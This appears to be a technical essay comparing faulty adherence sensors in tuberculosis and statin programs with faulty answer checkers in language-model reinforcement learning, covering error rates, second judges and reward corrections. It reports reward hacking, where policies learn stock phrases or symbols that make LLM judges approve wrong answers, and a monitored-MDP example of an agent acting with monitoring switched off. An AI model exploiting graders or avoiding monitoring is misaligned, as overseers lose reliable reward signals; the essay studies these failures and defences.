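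In medicine, *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does not assume that two tests measuring the same biological process are independent. Independence is also a poor assumption for language models that judge the same answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

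Researchers can add terms for related errors, but these require more data. In *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, a study of COVID-19 tests, two tests in three populations provided nine independent numbers for seven unknowns. Adding one term for related misses and one for related false positives raised the unknowns to nine, leaving no spare numbers. Even with enough data, a good fit may not show which assumptions are correct. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions about related errors can all fit well and still give different sensitivities.

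The second assumption is also hard to meet in AI training. Splitting problems into easy and hard would produce two populations with different success rates, but a checker may miss more correct answers on the hard problems. For a developer who can afford a few hundred expert grades, the random audit is more trustworthy.

### Testing with answers known to be correct

For some tasks, an auditor can generate answers that are known to be correct without grading. Xin rewrote 4,990 mathematical answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a period or changing the form of a fraction. If a checker rejects a rewrite it is supposed to handle, the rejection is a false negative. Xin tested four checkers with 43 kinds of change, including some that altered the meaning, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

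| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-stage checker using the algebra library SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

The last column helps identify what to repair. The SymPy checker accepted every rewrite it processed without crashing, so its developers need to fix the crashes rather than the comparison. Math-Verify always returned a verdict but rejected many of the rewrites.

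The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Nearly half of those disagreements involved forms that the plain-expression setting doesn't claim to handle, and Xin excluded these forms from that setting's acceptance rate. Still, a developer who reports a Math-Verify score without naming the setting has left out something that could change the score a great deal.

For the default setting, 93% of the failures involved whitespace or punctuation, partly because about half of the rewrites Xin tested were of this kind. The default setting rejected 37% of these 15,704 rewrites and almost the same share of the 634 rewritten mathematical sets. As Xin notes, real models don't produce the different kinds of rewrites equally often. The acceptance rates are therefore a good guide to what needs fixing, but they don't give the miss rate on a model's actual outputs.

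The same technique can find false positives if the change makes an answer wrong. Xin added one to correct whole-number answers. The SymPy checker rejected every altered answer when the correct answer was below 10,000, but accepted every one it could judge when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Its rule allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000.

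Software testers use fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated answers to mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks and ran a lenient and a strict checker on each. Ray was mainly looking for false positives, so the interesting cases were answers that only the lenient checker accepted. Someone has to inspect these answers, because the strict checker may have wrongly rejected a valid one. Ray warns that checkers can become too strict when a task allows several formats.

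Fuzzing can measure misses only if some of the generated answers are correct. In Ray's main tests, 80 of every 200 mathematics answers were correct, but none of the answers to the coding and tool-use tasks were. A checker that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on those two sets. Something like this happened when Ray tested an existing validator for JSON, a common data format. It accepted none of 80 faulty tool requests, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

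Generated tests find only the blind spots that someone thought to test. Math-Verify accepted all 40 of Ray's correct mathematics answers, but its default setting failed on a fifth of Xin's rewrites. Few designers would have thought to test for a case like the Zimbabwean teenager who lifted out his pillbox's inner tray and used it without opening the device. A random sample of real rejections can reveal valid behavior that nobody had imagined.

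### Where misses concentrate

An audit should also report results by task. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests language models on writing checkers for agent tasks. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong. In one batch, about a third of the 222 checkers did this. Replacing these checkers would remove most of the false rejections, so it is a better response than making every checker more lenient.

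Problem difficulty can matter just as much. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided problems into four equal groups by how often 15 language models solved them. They sampled 5,000 correct responses from each group and counted how many GPT-4o rejected when it judged them without an answer key. GPT-4o rejected 0.6% of the correct responses in the easiest group and 49.0% in the hardest.

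GPT-4o often worked out its own solution and compared the response with it, so it could reject a correct response when its own solution was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false rejections contained a mistake of this kind. A checker with a reliable answer key wouldn't have this particular weakness, and a judge newer than GPT-4o would presumably start to fail on harder problems. But a developer who trains a model at the limit of what the judge can solve should expect the same pattern.

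### How errors change as the policy improves

A single audit can go out of date during training. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect because their wrong solutions are more coherent. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. This rejection rate is the judge's specificity, and Youden's J can't be higher than specificity, so J was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's solutions.

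This experiment compared different models rather than one model during training, and the judges had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that checkers with an answer key change in the same way. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which would also help test the hypothesis.

A miss rate can fall even when the sensor hasn't improved. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the miss rate of the checker that rejected English dropped quickly, but only because the models had learned to avoid being rejected.

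A checker's miss rate, the share of correct answers it rejects, can fall because the checker has improved or because the policy produces fewer of the kinds of answers it wrongly rejects. To tell these cases apart, developers can save correct answers reached by every known method before training and run the checker on them again at each audit. If the miss rate falls on the policy's current outputs but not on the saved answers, the policy's outputs have changed. If it falls on both, the checker has probably improved. The saved set can't include methods that the policy discovers later, so auditors also need fresh samples.

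### Warning signs between audits

Expert grading is too expensive to do constantly, but cheaper signals can show when it's needed. One is a score that rises while an independent outcome stays the same or gets worse. In the statin trials, payments raised the number of bottle openings without a clear effect on cholesterol. In the HIV-prevention trial, women reported near-perfect adherence, but the drug didn't reduce infections.

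False reports probably caused the gap between score and outcome in the HIV trial, while unrecorded doses among the unpaid patients may have caused it in the statin trials. Such a gap is therefore a reason to audit both acceptances and rejections.

Gupta and Joshi recommend recording a more trusted score alongside the reward during AI training. They cite an experiment on logic puzzles in which the two began to diverge after about 250 training steps. The trusted score needs to accept valid solutions that the reward's checker misses. If both miss the same solutions, they can rise together while true performance falls.

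Another warning sign is that the policy uses fewer different routes. Developers should count routes among all the outputs that graders find correct, because the outputs the checker accepts already exclude whatever it can't recognize. They can also track pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If average accuracy rises while pass@k falls for large k, the policy has become more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others.

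Gupta and Joshi describe a case where average accuracy hid such losses. The models trained on their own majority answers instead of an answer key. They lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed level or rose.

Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, a measure of how random a model's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training. A model can vary its wording a great deal while always using the same method.

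The variety of a policy's solutions can shrink even when the checker is perfect, so developers need to look at which methods are disappearing. If the checker often rejects correct answers reached by those methods, a blind spot is a likely cause. Developers should then pause training and fix the checker while the policy still uses those methods often enough to relearn them.

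## Adding a second check for rejected work

The simplest way to catch valid work that a sensor misses is to keep the sensor and send only the work it rejects to a second judge. A clinic might phone patients whose pill bottles stayed shut, and a training program might have a language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker marked wrong.

### How the errors combine

A second check of this kind can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. Sensitivity can therefore only rise, and so can the false-positive rate:

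combined sensitivity = Se + (1 − Se) × r

combined false-positive rate = FP + (1 − FP) × w

Se is the first sensor's sensitivity, and FP is its false-positive rate. The second judge recovers a share r of the sensor's misses and wrongly overturns a share w of the sensor's correct rejections.

The invented bottle cap had a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Suppose a nurse phones patients about every silent day, and credits 80% of the doses they took on those days and 20% of the doses they skipped. Sensitivity rises to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 97%, but the false-positive rate rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 28%, so Youden's J falls from 0.75 to 0.69. J falls even though the nurse judges fairly well, because she reviews only 15% of all taken doses but 90% of all skipped ones. To raise J, she would have to credit fewer than about 13% of the skipped doses she reviews.

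Even a perfect second judge can't remove the first sensor's false positives, because it reviews only rejected work. The highest possible J is therefore the first sensor's specificity, which is 0.90 for the cap.

Anyone using these formulas has to measure r and w on rejected work. A judge that recognizes 95% of all correct answers may still recover few of the correct answers the sensor rejected if both tend to reject the same unusual answers.

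### Health workers who could add doses

In India's 99DOTS program, health workers were supposed to contact patients who hadn't called, and could then add doses to the record. The workers relied on what patients told them, according to Subbaraman and colleagues. Thomas and colleagues compared the record with urine tests twice, once using only the patients' calls and once including the added doses. Zary and colleagues give the counts.

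| | Calls only | Calls and added doses |
|---|---|---|
| Drug in urine, recorded as adherent | 368 | 446 |
| Drug in urine, recorded as nonadherent | 157 | 79 |
| No drug in urine, recorded as adherent | 28 | 44 |
| No drug in urine, recorded as nonadherent | 44 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% |
| Specificity | 61% | 39% |
| Accuracy (share of patients classified correctly) | 69% | 79% |
| Youden's J | 0.31 | 0.24 |

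The health workers recovered 78 of the 157 misses, so r was 50%. They also cleared 16 of the 44 patients whom the phone record had correctly flagged, so w was 36%. Thomas and colleagues suggest that patients hesitated to admit missed doses to a health worker. The second check also added little independent evidence, because a phone call and a conversation both depend on what the patient reports.

Accuracy rose because it counts every patient equally and most of them were taking the drug. The health workers corrected 78 records and introduced errors into 16, a net gain of 62. J fell because it gives the two groups equal weight regardless of size. The workers corrected the records of 15% of the patients who were taking the drug, but introduced errors into the records of 22% of those who weren't. Accuracy can be a poor guide when one group is much larger. Listing all 597 patients as adherent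 would have been 88% accurate, with a J of 0.

The fall in J is small, and with only 72 patients off the drug, it could be due to chance. The stricter scoring rule that Subbaraman and colleagues used gives a similar result, with accuracy rising from 62% to 83% and J falling from 0.31 to 0.22. But that analysis used the same cohort, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A health ministry that only wants to know how many patients are taking their medicine should prefer the record with added doses. Its adherence estimate of 82% was closer to the urine tests' 88% than the 66% from calls alone. Part of that improvement comes from errors canceling out, since 44 patients wrongly counted as adherent offset some of the 79 wrongly counted as nonadherent.

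For a clinic deciding whom to visit, the number of patients off the drug it would find matters more than accuracy or J. The calls alone flagged 201 people, 44 of them off the drug. After the health workers' additions, the list had 107 people, 28 of them off the drug. If the clinic can make only 100 visits, it would find about 26 of these patients from the shorter list and 22 from the longer one. If it can visit everyone, it would find 16 more from the longer list.

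In a payment program, J measures the incentive to take the pill. The added doses would have cut it from 31 cents on the dollar to 24, but they would also have halved the share of pill-takers who went unpaid, from 30% to 15%. A program might accept the weaker incentive to treat those patients fairly. Roughly, the second check was worth having if wrongly clearing a patient does less than about five times as much harm as wrongly flagging one (78 / 16). With tuberculosis, wrongly clearing a patient may well do more harm than that, because an unnoticed lapse can lead to relapse or drug resistance.

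A better second check would use different evidence, such as urine tests, which both teams suggest studying for routine monitoring. If health workers had tested the 201 patients who did not call, a perfectly accurate test would have identified all 157 who had taken the drug, and J would have doubled to 0.61. The only remaining errors would have been the 28 patients who called without taking the drug.

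### From 58% to 99% in Uganda

Kiwanuka, Kityamuwesi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB*, followed 462 patients at 18 Ugandan health facilities. The median patient phoned in 58.4% of doses. The monthly median fell from 71.4% at the start of treatment to 46.4% in the sixth month. When the researchers also counted doses that health workers had confirmed, the overall median was 99.4%, and the monthly median was 100% in every month after the first.

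Many of the missing calls were surely for doses that patients had taken. In a survey of 83 patients, 37% said they sometimes forgot to call after taking their pills, and nearly half had trouble with phone charging or the network. But the 99.4% figure isn't a reliable count of doses taken, because nobody tested patients for the drug. Health workers confirmed doses through patients' own reports, sometimes by phone.

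A judge who approves nearly everything will produce a figure near 100% whatever patients do. If health workers confirmed every dose a patient took and 94% of those she skipped, her record would show 99.4% when she had taken only 90% (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.94). If they never confirmed a skipped dose, the same record would mean she took at least 99.4%. The Ugandan data can't distinguish these cases.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Of the 22 health workers surveyed, 20 said they counted leftover pills at refill visits, so they may have had better evidence than a patient's word for some doses. But 409 patients had at least one stretch of more than three days without calling, and health workers documented a follow-up call or an extra visit for only 64% of them. Some of the rest may have confirmed their doses at routine appointments. Kiwanuka and colleagues cite the Indian urine results to support high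 adherence, but those came from another country and showed 88%, not 99%.

### A small model that rechecks rejected answers

*TinyV* is a detailed test of the same repair in AI training. The researchers began by auditing Prime Verifier, a rule-based mathematics checker. They had a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each problem in a large dataset four times, and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the check. Two larger language models regraded these responses, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both models approved it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct.

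The paper's abstract mistakenly presents this 38.5% wrong-rejection share as a share of all the model's responses. A manual review of 200 answers that both models had approved found only one mistake, so the approvals were reliable. But the review didn't measure how many correct answers the two models had missed, so the true share may be higher than 38.5%.

The most common cause was natural language in the response or the reference. For example, one reference answer was "Any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". Formatting was second, such as a missing space, and notation was third, such as writing k < −5 where the reference gave (−∞, −5).

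These errors also took questions out of training. Early in one run, the rules marked all eight attempts wrong on half of the questions. When language models regraded the attempts, that share fell to 35%. So the model had solved roughly 15% of the questions at least once but learned nothing from them.

The researchers' remedy, also called TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and replies "True" or "False". They trained it on 159,000 labeled examples, half of them correct answers. It runs only after Prime Verifier rejects an answer. The next table compares two models trained with the rules alone and with TinyV as a backup, on 5,000 questions chosen because the rules had wrongly rejected answers to them.

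| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: rules | Qwen2.5-7B: rules and TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

TinyV raised the average by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other, and added about 6% to the time per training step. A version that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict gave similar results but took 54 hours instead of 19.

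Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from questions whose answers the rules tend to reject. Without it, the average gains are only 0.2 and 1.6 points. These gains may be small partly because Prime Verifier graded the other three tests, so any progress on answers it can't recognize would not have shown up. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, and if it is lenient in similar ways to TinyV, part of the ten-point gain could come from learning to give answers that only a lenient grader would accept.

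Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. Without it, nobody can calculate w or tell how many of the recovered answers were correct. Suppose a judge approves 90% of the correct answers it sees and 10% of the wrong ones. If 38.5% of the rejected answers are correct, as in the audit, about 15% of its approvals will be mistakes. On harder questions, where perhaps 5% of the rejected answers are correct, about two-thirds of its approvals will be mistakes.

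Some of the labels are concerning. The researchers' list of harmless differences includes answering 85.71 when the reference is 600/7, and 1.3% when it is 1.27%. Whether such an answer is correct depends on how much precision the question required. A judge trained to accept rounding may accept it even when the task required more precision.

### Choosing what to review

A program can review every rejection automatically, wait for someone to ask, or review only certain cases. Automatic review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If patients have to appeal, those who don't know about the rule or are reluctant to complain will stay unpaid. Someone who skipped a dose can also appeal as easily as someone who took it. Staff can also stop following up on missing calls. In *Outcomes and implementation challenges of using daily treatment regimens*, a study of the 99DOTS program in the Indian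 state of Karnataka, one patient described trying up to ten times to get a call through. Health workers came to assume that a missing call meant a technical fault, and took no action.

The published code for *TinyV* reviews every rejection by default. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes the training of an AI search agent, takes a similar approach. Its rules either accept an answer or return "inconclusive", and a language model then judges the inconclusive answers, such as paraphrases or a different name for the same person. Because the rules return "inconclusive" instead of "wrong", their failure to recognize an answer is not treated as evidence that the answer is wrong.

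Another option is to call the second judge only when every attempt at a question has failed. Gupta and Joshi report that this worked for a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. The policy learned to exploit that model when it supplied the whole reward, but not when it scored only the questions with no accepted answer. This lets the policy learn from questions that would otherwise provide no training signal. But it doesn't help when the checker accepts one route and rejects another on the same question. In the earlier group, with two accepted route A answers and four rejected route B answers, training would still penalize the four correct route B answers.

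The second judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. In TinyV's prompt, the judge's job is to find answers that are "essentially correct" but marked wrong because of "minor discrepancies". A judge that expects the first sensor to make mistakes may overrule it too readily. Developers could test this by giving the judge the same answers with a neutral prompt, and by mixing in accepted answers and known wrong ones so that it can't infer the first verdict. Hiding the verdict does deprive the judge of some evidence, since a rejected answer is more likely to be wrong. One compromise is to tell the judge what share of past rejections were mistaken, without suggesting that this one probably is.

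A second check of rejected work can only add false positives, so someone should also review a random sample of accepted work. The sample should include extra cases that the second judge approved. In the Indian data, 7% of the patients accepted on the phone record had no drug in their urine, compared with 17% of those the health workers added.

If the second judge keeps approving the same kind of answer, developers can confirm that it is valid and add it to the rules. The rules then accept it every time with almost no computation, and persuasive wording can't make them accept something else. Fixing just the whitespace and punctuation errors that Xin found in Math-Verify's default setting would raise its acceptance of valid rewrites from about 80% to nearly 99%, if the fix always worked. But rules can't cover everything, especially answers in ordinary language. New rules also need testing on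 answers that are nearly right, because a loose rule can accept wrong answers, like the numerical tolerance that accepted 10,001 for 10,000.

### When the second judge can be persuaded

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which usually slows training and sometimes lowers the final result. A language model that rechecks those rejections can introduce false positives, approving wrong answers that a policy then learns to produce. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could get wrong answers approved. Such phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Those judges are now old, but larger models weren't reliably safer. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

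Running the rules first doesn't protect the second judge from exploitation, because the judge reviews every answer the rules reject. Suppose the rules accept 85% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Of the answers the rules reject, the judge at first accepts 80% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Then the policy learns a phrase that gets the judge to accept an answer 90% of the time, and puts it in every answer.

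| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 85% | 1% | 0.84 |
| Rules and judge, before the phrase | 97% | 3% | 0.94 |
| Rules and judge, after the phrase | 98.5% | 90% | 0.08 |

A test on fixed answers before training would show only the first two rows, so the second check would look like a clear improvement. Huang and colleagues' self-trained backup checker similarly did well on fixed responses and then rewarded gibberish. People can also learn to exploit a second check. If a patient finds that saying "I took it but forgot to call" always works, she has little reason to take the dose or to call. The Indian health workers cleared more than a third of the correctly flagged patients in a program that didn't pay for doses, and payments would give patients another reason to say they had taken them.

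A low false-positive rate at the start doesn't rule this out. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, and the policy stopped improving. When they halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, probably because it pushed the policy to guess consistently too high or too low. Their margins were far wider than ordinary rounding, so a judge that accepts 1.3% when the correct answer is 1.27% should do much less damage.

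Gupta and Joshi conclude that replacing rules with a judge trades a mild error for a dangerous one only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. Adding a judge behind the rules is likewise dangerous only if the policy can find and repeat whatever fools the judge, which suggests several ways to limit the risk.

One way to make the judge harder to fool is to show it less of the response. TinyV receives only the final answer, so a confident explanation elsewhere can't affect its verdict, though a policy could still put a persuasive phrase in the final answer. Developers can also train the judge on phrases known to fool it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that they had caused. But a new search found other phrases that still made the retrained judges accept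 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one training step in ten, policies that would otherwise have stopped improving mostly recovered. For policies that would have collapsed, they needed it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker, while also learning to solve the problem. A developer who can use a perfect checker that often may not need the faulty one.

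The strongest protection is a second judge that relies on evidence the policy or patient can't easily fake. For a patient who didn't call, that evidence could be a urine test. For a rejected formula, software could substitute random numbers into both the answer and the reference and compare the results. Neither check works for every task. When the only option is a judge that can be persuaded, the people running the system should at least track how many rewards come from its approvals. If that number jumps while the rules accept no more answers than before, someone should read the approved answers before training continues.

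## Correcting the reward when the sensor cannot be replaced

When the people running a program cannot afford a better sensor or a second check of everything the current one rejects, they can still change how they turn the sensor's record into a reward, or ask for the work in a form the sensor can register.

### Dividing out the average error

If a sensor's errors depend only on whether the work is valid, then on average

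recorded reward = FP + J × true reward

Here FP is the false-positive rate, and the true reward is 1 for valid work and 0 for anything else. Solving for the true reward gives a correction:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − FP) / J

The hypothetical bottle cap records an opening on 85% of days when the patient takes her pill and 10% of days when she skips it, so its FP is 0.10 and its J is 0.75. If each pill would earn her $1 with a perfect sensor, a day with a recorded opening should earn (1 − 0.10) / 0.75 = $1.20, and a day without one should cost her 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13 cents. She then averages $1.00 a day if she always takes her pill and nothing if she never does.

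If a weak radio causes the misses, every patient gets close to these averages within a few months. If pillboxes cause them, no patient does, because one who takes every pill from the bottle earns $1.20 a day, while one who takes every pill from her own box loses 13 cents a day. Before the correction, the patient using her own box broke even.

In AI training, GRPO would cancel this correction. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes nothing. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the errors. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the correction still has an effect, but it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from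 the starting model, which a developer could also do by weakening the penalty.

El Mansouri and colleagues tried the correction with the two error-prone reward models they had measured, AceMath and the Llama-based one. Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 2.3 to 6.7 points. They also ran GRPO with the corrected reward and the usual division by the standard deviation, which by their own algebra is the same as no correction. This run scored 3.7 points lower than uncorrected training with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. They take the drop as evidence that the correction needs both parts, but it looks more like ordinary variation between runs, and four of the six gains are smaller than 3.7 points.

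When the errors are random and their rates are known, the correction usually recovers only part of the loss. With 30% false positives and 40% misses, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.9% on the MATH benchmark without the correction and 31.6% with it, compared with 52.2% when trained without errors. In four of 16 such tests with Dr. GRPO, all on small Llama models, the corrected run outperformed training without errors.

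Usually someone has to estimate the rates from labeled answers, and the number of labels needed grows with 1/J². By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing an estimate of J within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 2,500 correct and 2,500 wrong answers for AceMath, whose J is 0.59, and about 88,000 of each for a checker with a J of 0.1.

### Correcting with only the miss rate

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call correcting the reward itself a backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only the miss rate and reweights the terms of the training update so that the update points in the right direction on average.

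One rule with this property gives each accepted answer a weight of m, the miss rate, and each rejected answer a weight of m − 1. With the bottle cap's error rates, those weights are +0.15 and −0.85. The average weight is then

- 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0 for a correct answer
- 0.10 × 0.15 − 0.90 × 0.85 = −0.75 for a wrong answer

The forward correction gives correct answers an average weight of zero and makes wrong answers less likely, without using the false-positive rate. Its weights also stay small when the checker is poor. If the false-positive rate and the miss rate were both 45%, the forward correction would assign 0.45 to an acceptance and −0.55 to a rejection. The backward correction would assign 5.5 and −4.5, so each grading error would have a much larger effect.

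Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues estimated the miss rate during training by having a small language model check about 10% of the answers that the rules rejected. In a test where the misses depended on the answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, versus 20.4 for uncorrected training. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The larger gain is encouraging because format-dependent misses are a kind of blind spot. But a policy can often avoid these misses by changing its format, as the models trained by Egashira and colleagues did, and the correction may have helped the policy find the accepted format sooner. It would not help in this way with a valid route that the sensor rejects in every form.

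### Why an average rate leaves the blind spot in place

In the earlier two-route example, the checker accepts 95% of route A's correct answers but only 30% of route B's. It never accepts a wrong answer, so J equals sensitivity. If the policy produces equal numbers of correct answers by each route, the average sensitivity is 62.5%.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 0.60 | 0.90 |
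| Recorded success | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Recorded success divided by the average sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Recorded success divided by the route's own sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.90 |

After the average correction, A still earns more than twice as much as B. Choosing a different average wouldn't help, because subtracting the same number from every reward and dividing them all by the same positive number can't change which route earns more. The forward weights above have the same limitation, since they are the recorded reward minus the sensitivity.

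Dividing the reward for each accepted answer by its route's sensitivity restores the right order. An accepted A answer receives 1.05, and an accepted B answer receives 3.33 to make up for the ones the checker missed. This requires the software to identify which route produced each accepted answer. If it identifies B by its notation, the policy could write A's answers in that notation and get the higher reward for the same work.

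Someone also has to estimate the checker's sensitivity on B's answers. If experts find 20 correct B answers and the checker accepted 6 of them, the 95% interval for that sensitivity runs from about 15% to 52%. B's corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 0.52, which is still below A's, to 1.86, which is impossible because a success rate cannot exceed 1.

The corrected reward gets noisier as the sensor's sensitivity falls, even if that sensitivity is known exactly. The next table shows how many attempts are needed to estimate B's true success rate of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.1.

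| Share of B's correct answers accepted | Payment per accepted answer | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 |
| 30% | 3.33 | 219 |
| 5% | 20 | 1,719 |
| 1% | 100 | 8,919 |
| 0% | undefined | no number is enough |

The last row describes a patient who takes every pill from her own box. She never triggers the cap, so it records no doses to pay extra for.

El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all questions and left question-specific rates to future work. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested errors that do depend on the question. They trained a model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes. Even with the true error rates, Cai and colleagues' forward correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Four other modified training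 methods did no better, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data.

A wrong reference is worse than a blind spot because it makes the checker reject the correct answer and accept the mistake that matches the reference. On such a question J is zero or negative, whatever the average across questions is. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the average rates isn't enough to correct the reward, but it doesn't measure how well the correction would work if the checker's only errors were missed valid answers.

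Zhu and Kang found the same with human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and had to correct 372. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the originals. The forward correction didn't reliably close this gap, and for one model it did significantly worse than ordinary GRPO.

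### Methods that trust rejections

With a miss rate of zero, the forward weights become 0 for accepted answers and −1 for rejected ones, so the model learns only from rejected answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this situation. Its example is a programming problem with a few public tests. A program that fails any of them is wrong, but one that passes them all may still have bugs.

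Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty fades once the policy gives an answer a lower probability than the starting model did. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of answers in the group that the checker accepted, so a group with none accepted has no effect.

NOPO did better than GRPO, on average, at finding at least one correct solution in 16 attempts. Across five benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved an average of 46.9% of problems within 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. With a single attempt, GRPO did better than NOPO on the two coding benchmarks for which Xu and colleagues report single-attempt results, by 10 points on one and 4 on the other.

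NOPO relies on the checker's rejections being correct, but a checker with a blind spot rejects valid answers. In the earlier group of eight answers, NOPO would penalize all six that the checker rejected, including four correct ones from route B. It would give B no direct credit for answers the checker accepted. Since the checker rejects 73% of B's attempts and 43% of A's, B would tend to lose probability faster than A despite being right more often.

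A developer can use the wrong-rejection share to judge whether the assumption is safe. Xu and colleagues measured 3% to 4% when a language model looked for errors in its own mathematics solutions. For the Indian phone system, the figure was 78%. For public tests, they set it to zero because a correct program must pass every test. That is reasonable for a contest problem that specifies the output exactly, but not for the SWE-bench tests that required a function name missing from the task description.

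### Recording silence as missing

A scoring rule can also leave an entry blank. For a patient with a monitored bottle, the rule might be

adherence = days with an opening / days when the bottle was in use

Suppose a patient opens the bottle on 14 days and then travels for 16 days with a pillbox, taking every dose. Counting days without a recorded opening as missed doses gives her an adherence score of 47%, while excluding the trip gives her 100%. The Swiss transplant researchers excluded such periods for this reason.

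The rule fails if patients are more likely to have missing days when they skip their pills. Someone who takes 20 of 30 doses and reports the other ten days as travel also scores 100%. Excluding every day without a recorded opening would be worse, because nearly everyone would then have a perfect record. The program needs evidence beyond the missing signal that the sensor was out of use, such as a dead battery or travel dates given in advance.

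In AI training, a developer can leave an answer out of the update when the checker returns no verdict. Suppose the checker reports that it couldn't parse the four B answers in the group of eight. The remaining four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The B answers no longer get the −0.58 they received when the checker counted them as wrong, but they get no credit either, so B would still become less likely relative to A over time, though more slowly. If the checker misreads an answer and returns "wrong", the answer stays in the update and is still penalized.

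There is little evidence on this approach. The closest evidence concerns answers cut off by a length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing these answers adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. A short limit probably cuts off more answers that would have been correct.

### When the reward exists but nobody sees it

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem of missing rewards. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The paper adds a monitor that determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent receives either a number or a special symbol for "unobserved", which is different from zero. Its goal is still to maximize the real rewards, including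 those it never sees. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill still reduces the robot's total reward.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example where an agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, but monitoring carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off and earn a reward that the agent doesn't observe. The agent can learn this policy only if it has observed the reward at some point. A medication program could similarly ask a patient to use the monitored bottle for a month and then let her return to her pillbox, though she might be more careful about taking her pills during that month.

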